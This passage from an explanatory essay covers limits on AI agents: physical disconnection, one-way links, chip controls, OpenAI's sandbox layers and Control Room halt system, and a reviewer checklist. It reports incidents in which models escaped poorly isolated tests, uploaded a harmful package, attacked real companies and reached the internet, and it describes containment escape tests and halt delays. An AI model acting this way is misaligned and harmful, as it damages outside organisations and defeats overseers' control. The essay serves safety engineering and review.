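Provable limits therefore look most useful for narrow requirements on small devices, such as a maximum dose. Engineers would still have to test the physical assumptions, but they could stop worrying about one large class of programming errors.

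### Disconnection and one-way links

A computer with no network cable and no radio cannot send an order to a bank, however capable the model running on it is. Physical disconnection limits digital actions much as a mechanical stop limits a robot arm. This limit also depends partly on how people implement it. They have to remove the radio hardware rather than switch it off in a menu, and make sure that nobody reconnects the cable or carries files out without checking them.

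A one-way link is less drastic. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source only at the sending end and a detector only at the receiving end. Data cannot travel backwards because nothing at the receiving end can send light. This also means the receiver cannot request missing data, so the sender usually sends data more than once.

The gateways that protect a plant's safety system let readings out but no commands in. For an agent under test, the main danger is what it sends out, so its link should carry material in and nothing out. The agent's results must then leave by another route, such as a screen that a person reads, which makes that person part of the limit.

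If results must leave electronically, a slow link can limit how much data gets out. Copying a one-terabyte model over a link that carries 1,000 bytes a second would take about 32 years. The same link could carry a short harmful instruction in well under a second, so it protects much better against theft of the model than against damage to other systems.

### Test systems that were not isolated

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems. It later found a fourth, and in September 2026 it published its assessment of all four.

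All four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another model attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's.

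The test environments were not isolated, so the models did not have to defeat any isolation. Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented the incidents, and this seems right. But the company and its partner relied on a setting that nobody had adequately checked. Trying to reach an outside address from inside each exercise before it began would probably have revealed the open connection. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test-run records also missed an incident from January, which the company did not find until August.

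Anthropic also says secure infrastructure is only one of several necessary layers, since a model should behave well when other layers fail. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, but 30 per cent is far too high to rely on a model's behaviour alone.

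Disconnection protects only if someone decides to use it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. No isolation had failed, because the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test.

### How OpenAI contains and halts its models

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models evaded controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*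 (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert.

In October, OpenAI said it would no longer give its most advanced models internet access during training, as Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported. The models now search a large stored collection of web pages instead. Three barriers surround them:

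- a sandbox that restricts what each program may do
- a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer underneath
- a network boundary that blocks the whole group of computers from the internet

SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI has also redrawn its network boundaries so that one compromised job cannot by itself open a connection.

*OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026), a Chinese report on the change, says OpenAI has acknowledged that complete physical isolation is not currently feasible because the company needs outside services to run and monitor its experiments. Without physical disconnection, the barriers depend heavily on correct software and configuration.

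OpenAI tested its containment systems by giving some of its strongest models the source code, settings and documentation and telling them to escape. The models escaped from the virtual machines and found flaws that gave limited internet access through almost all the outside connections the systems needed. OpenAI was right to run this test, which was much more demanding than waiting for an accident. The results also show that a capable model can find many flaws in a system that experts designed to contain it, and repairing those flaws does not show that none remain.

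If the barriers fail, OpenAI relies on a halt system called Control Room. Each time a research job requests more output from a model, the system that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Cached permissions cause the delay, which the company is trying to eliminate. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the system that runs the model also refuses requests if Control Room breaks down or if someone disables or tampers with it.

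Control Room is software, but it acts outside the model and its safe state is no output. It works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in a program. It covers research jobs, while OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements.

The 35 seconds begin only after the decision to stop the job. If monitoring again took 15 minutes to detect a problem, an agent issuing one command a second could issue 900 commands before the alarm and up to 35 more after the decision. At the rate Knight Capital built up its unwanted positions, it would have added about $86 million in 35 seconds. Refusing further output also does not, by itself, stop a program the agent has already started on another computer.

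### Controls inside the chips

Chip-level controls limit who can run a model, while disconnection limits what a running model can reach. The Decoder describes OpenAI's proposal for AI chips that prove their identity cryptographically. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would stay encrypted until they reached a chip, and only authorised chips could decrypt them. A thief who copied the encrypted files could not run the model without an authorised chip, much as someone who stole a bomb fitted with a permissive action link could not arm it without the code.

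Such a chip does not restrict what the model does once it is running. An authorised chip would run a model that was attacking a website just as it would run one that was writing a letter. The Decoder lists the ability to operate offline as a separate measure, and an owner who wants to restrain an agent needs that too.

Governments can also control who receives advanced chips. Hatz describes proposals that treat chips like the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb. Such controls could keep some people from obtaining a dangerous model, but they do nothing about a mistake by a model that its owner is entitled to run.

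A chip could in principle go further and stop working unless it received a new licence every month. This would be a powerful way to shut down a model, but it would stop useful work as well as harmful work, and a month is far too long to wait in an emergency. The licence check would probably depend on firmware, so its owner would also need to protect the firmware's update route.

### Questions for a reviewer

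In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any advanced training run using trial and error continues. The company acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult. A reviewer can still ask for the same kind of argument about a single limit:

1. What exactly does the limit bound, and in what units? "The robot is safe" is not a limit, but "the arm pushes with at most 4 newtons" is.
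2. Which part would hold against an agent of any ability? If the answer is only that the agent has never tried to get past it, there may be no such part.
3. What has to be true of the wiring, settings and people, and who has checked it from the agent's side? For a claim of isolation, the reviewer should see a failed attempt to connect, not a screenshot of a setting.
4. How else could the agent cause the same harm? The answer should cover every machine, account and person it can reach.
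5. Where does the limit get its information? A sensor reading or summary that passes through the agent is not independent evidence.
6. Did another copy of the same model write or test any part of the limit?
7. How much harm could occur between the first bad action and a complete stop? The reviewer should add the time for detection, the decision and the halt, then multiply by the fastest rate at which the agent can act.
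8. What happens if the limit itself loses power or breaks?
9. Who has tried to defeat it, with how much time and information, and what did they find? A capable model with the full documentation makes a better tester than a stranger with an afternoon.
10. What changes would make the earlier answers out of date? A stronger motor, a new bank login or a second robot can undo a calculation even if the model stays the same.
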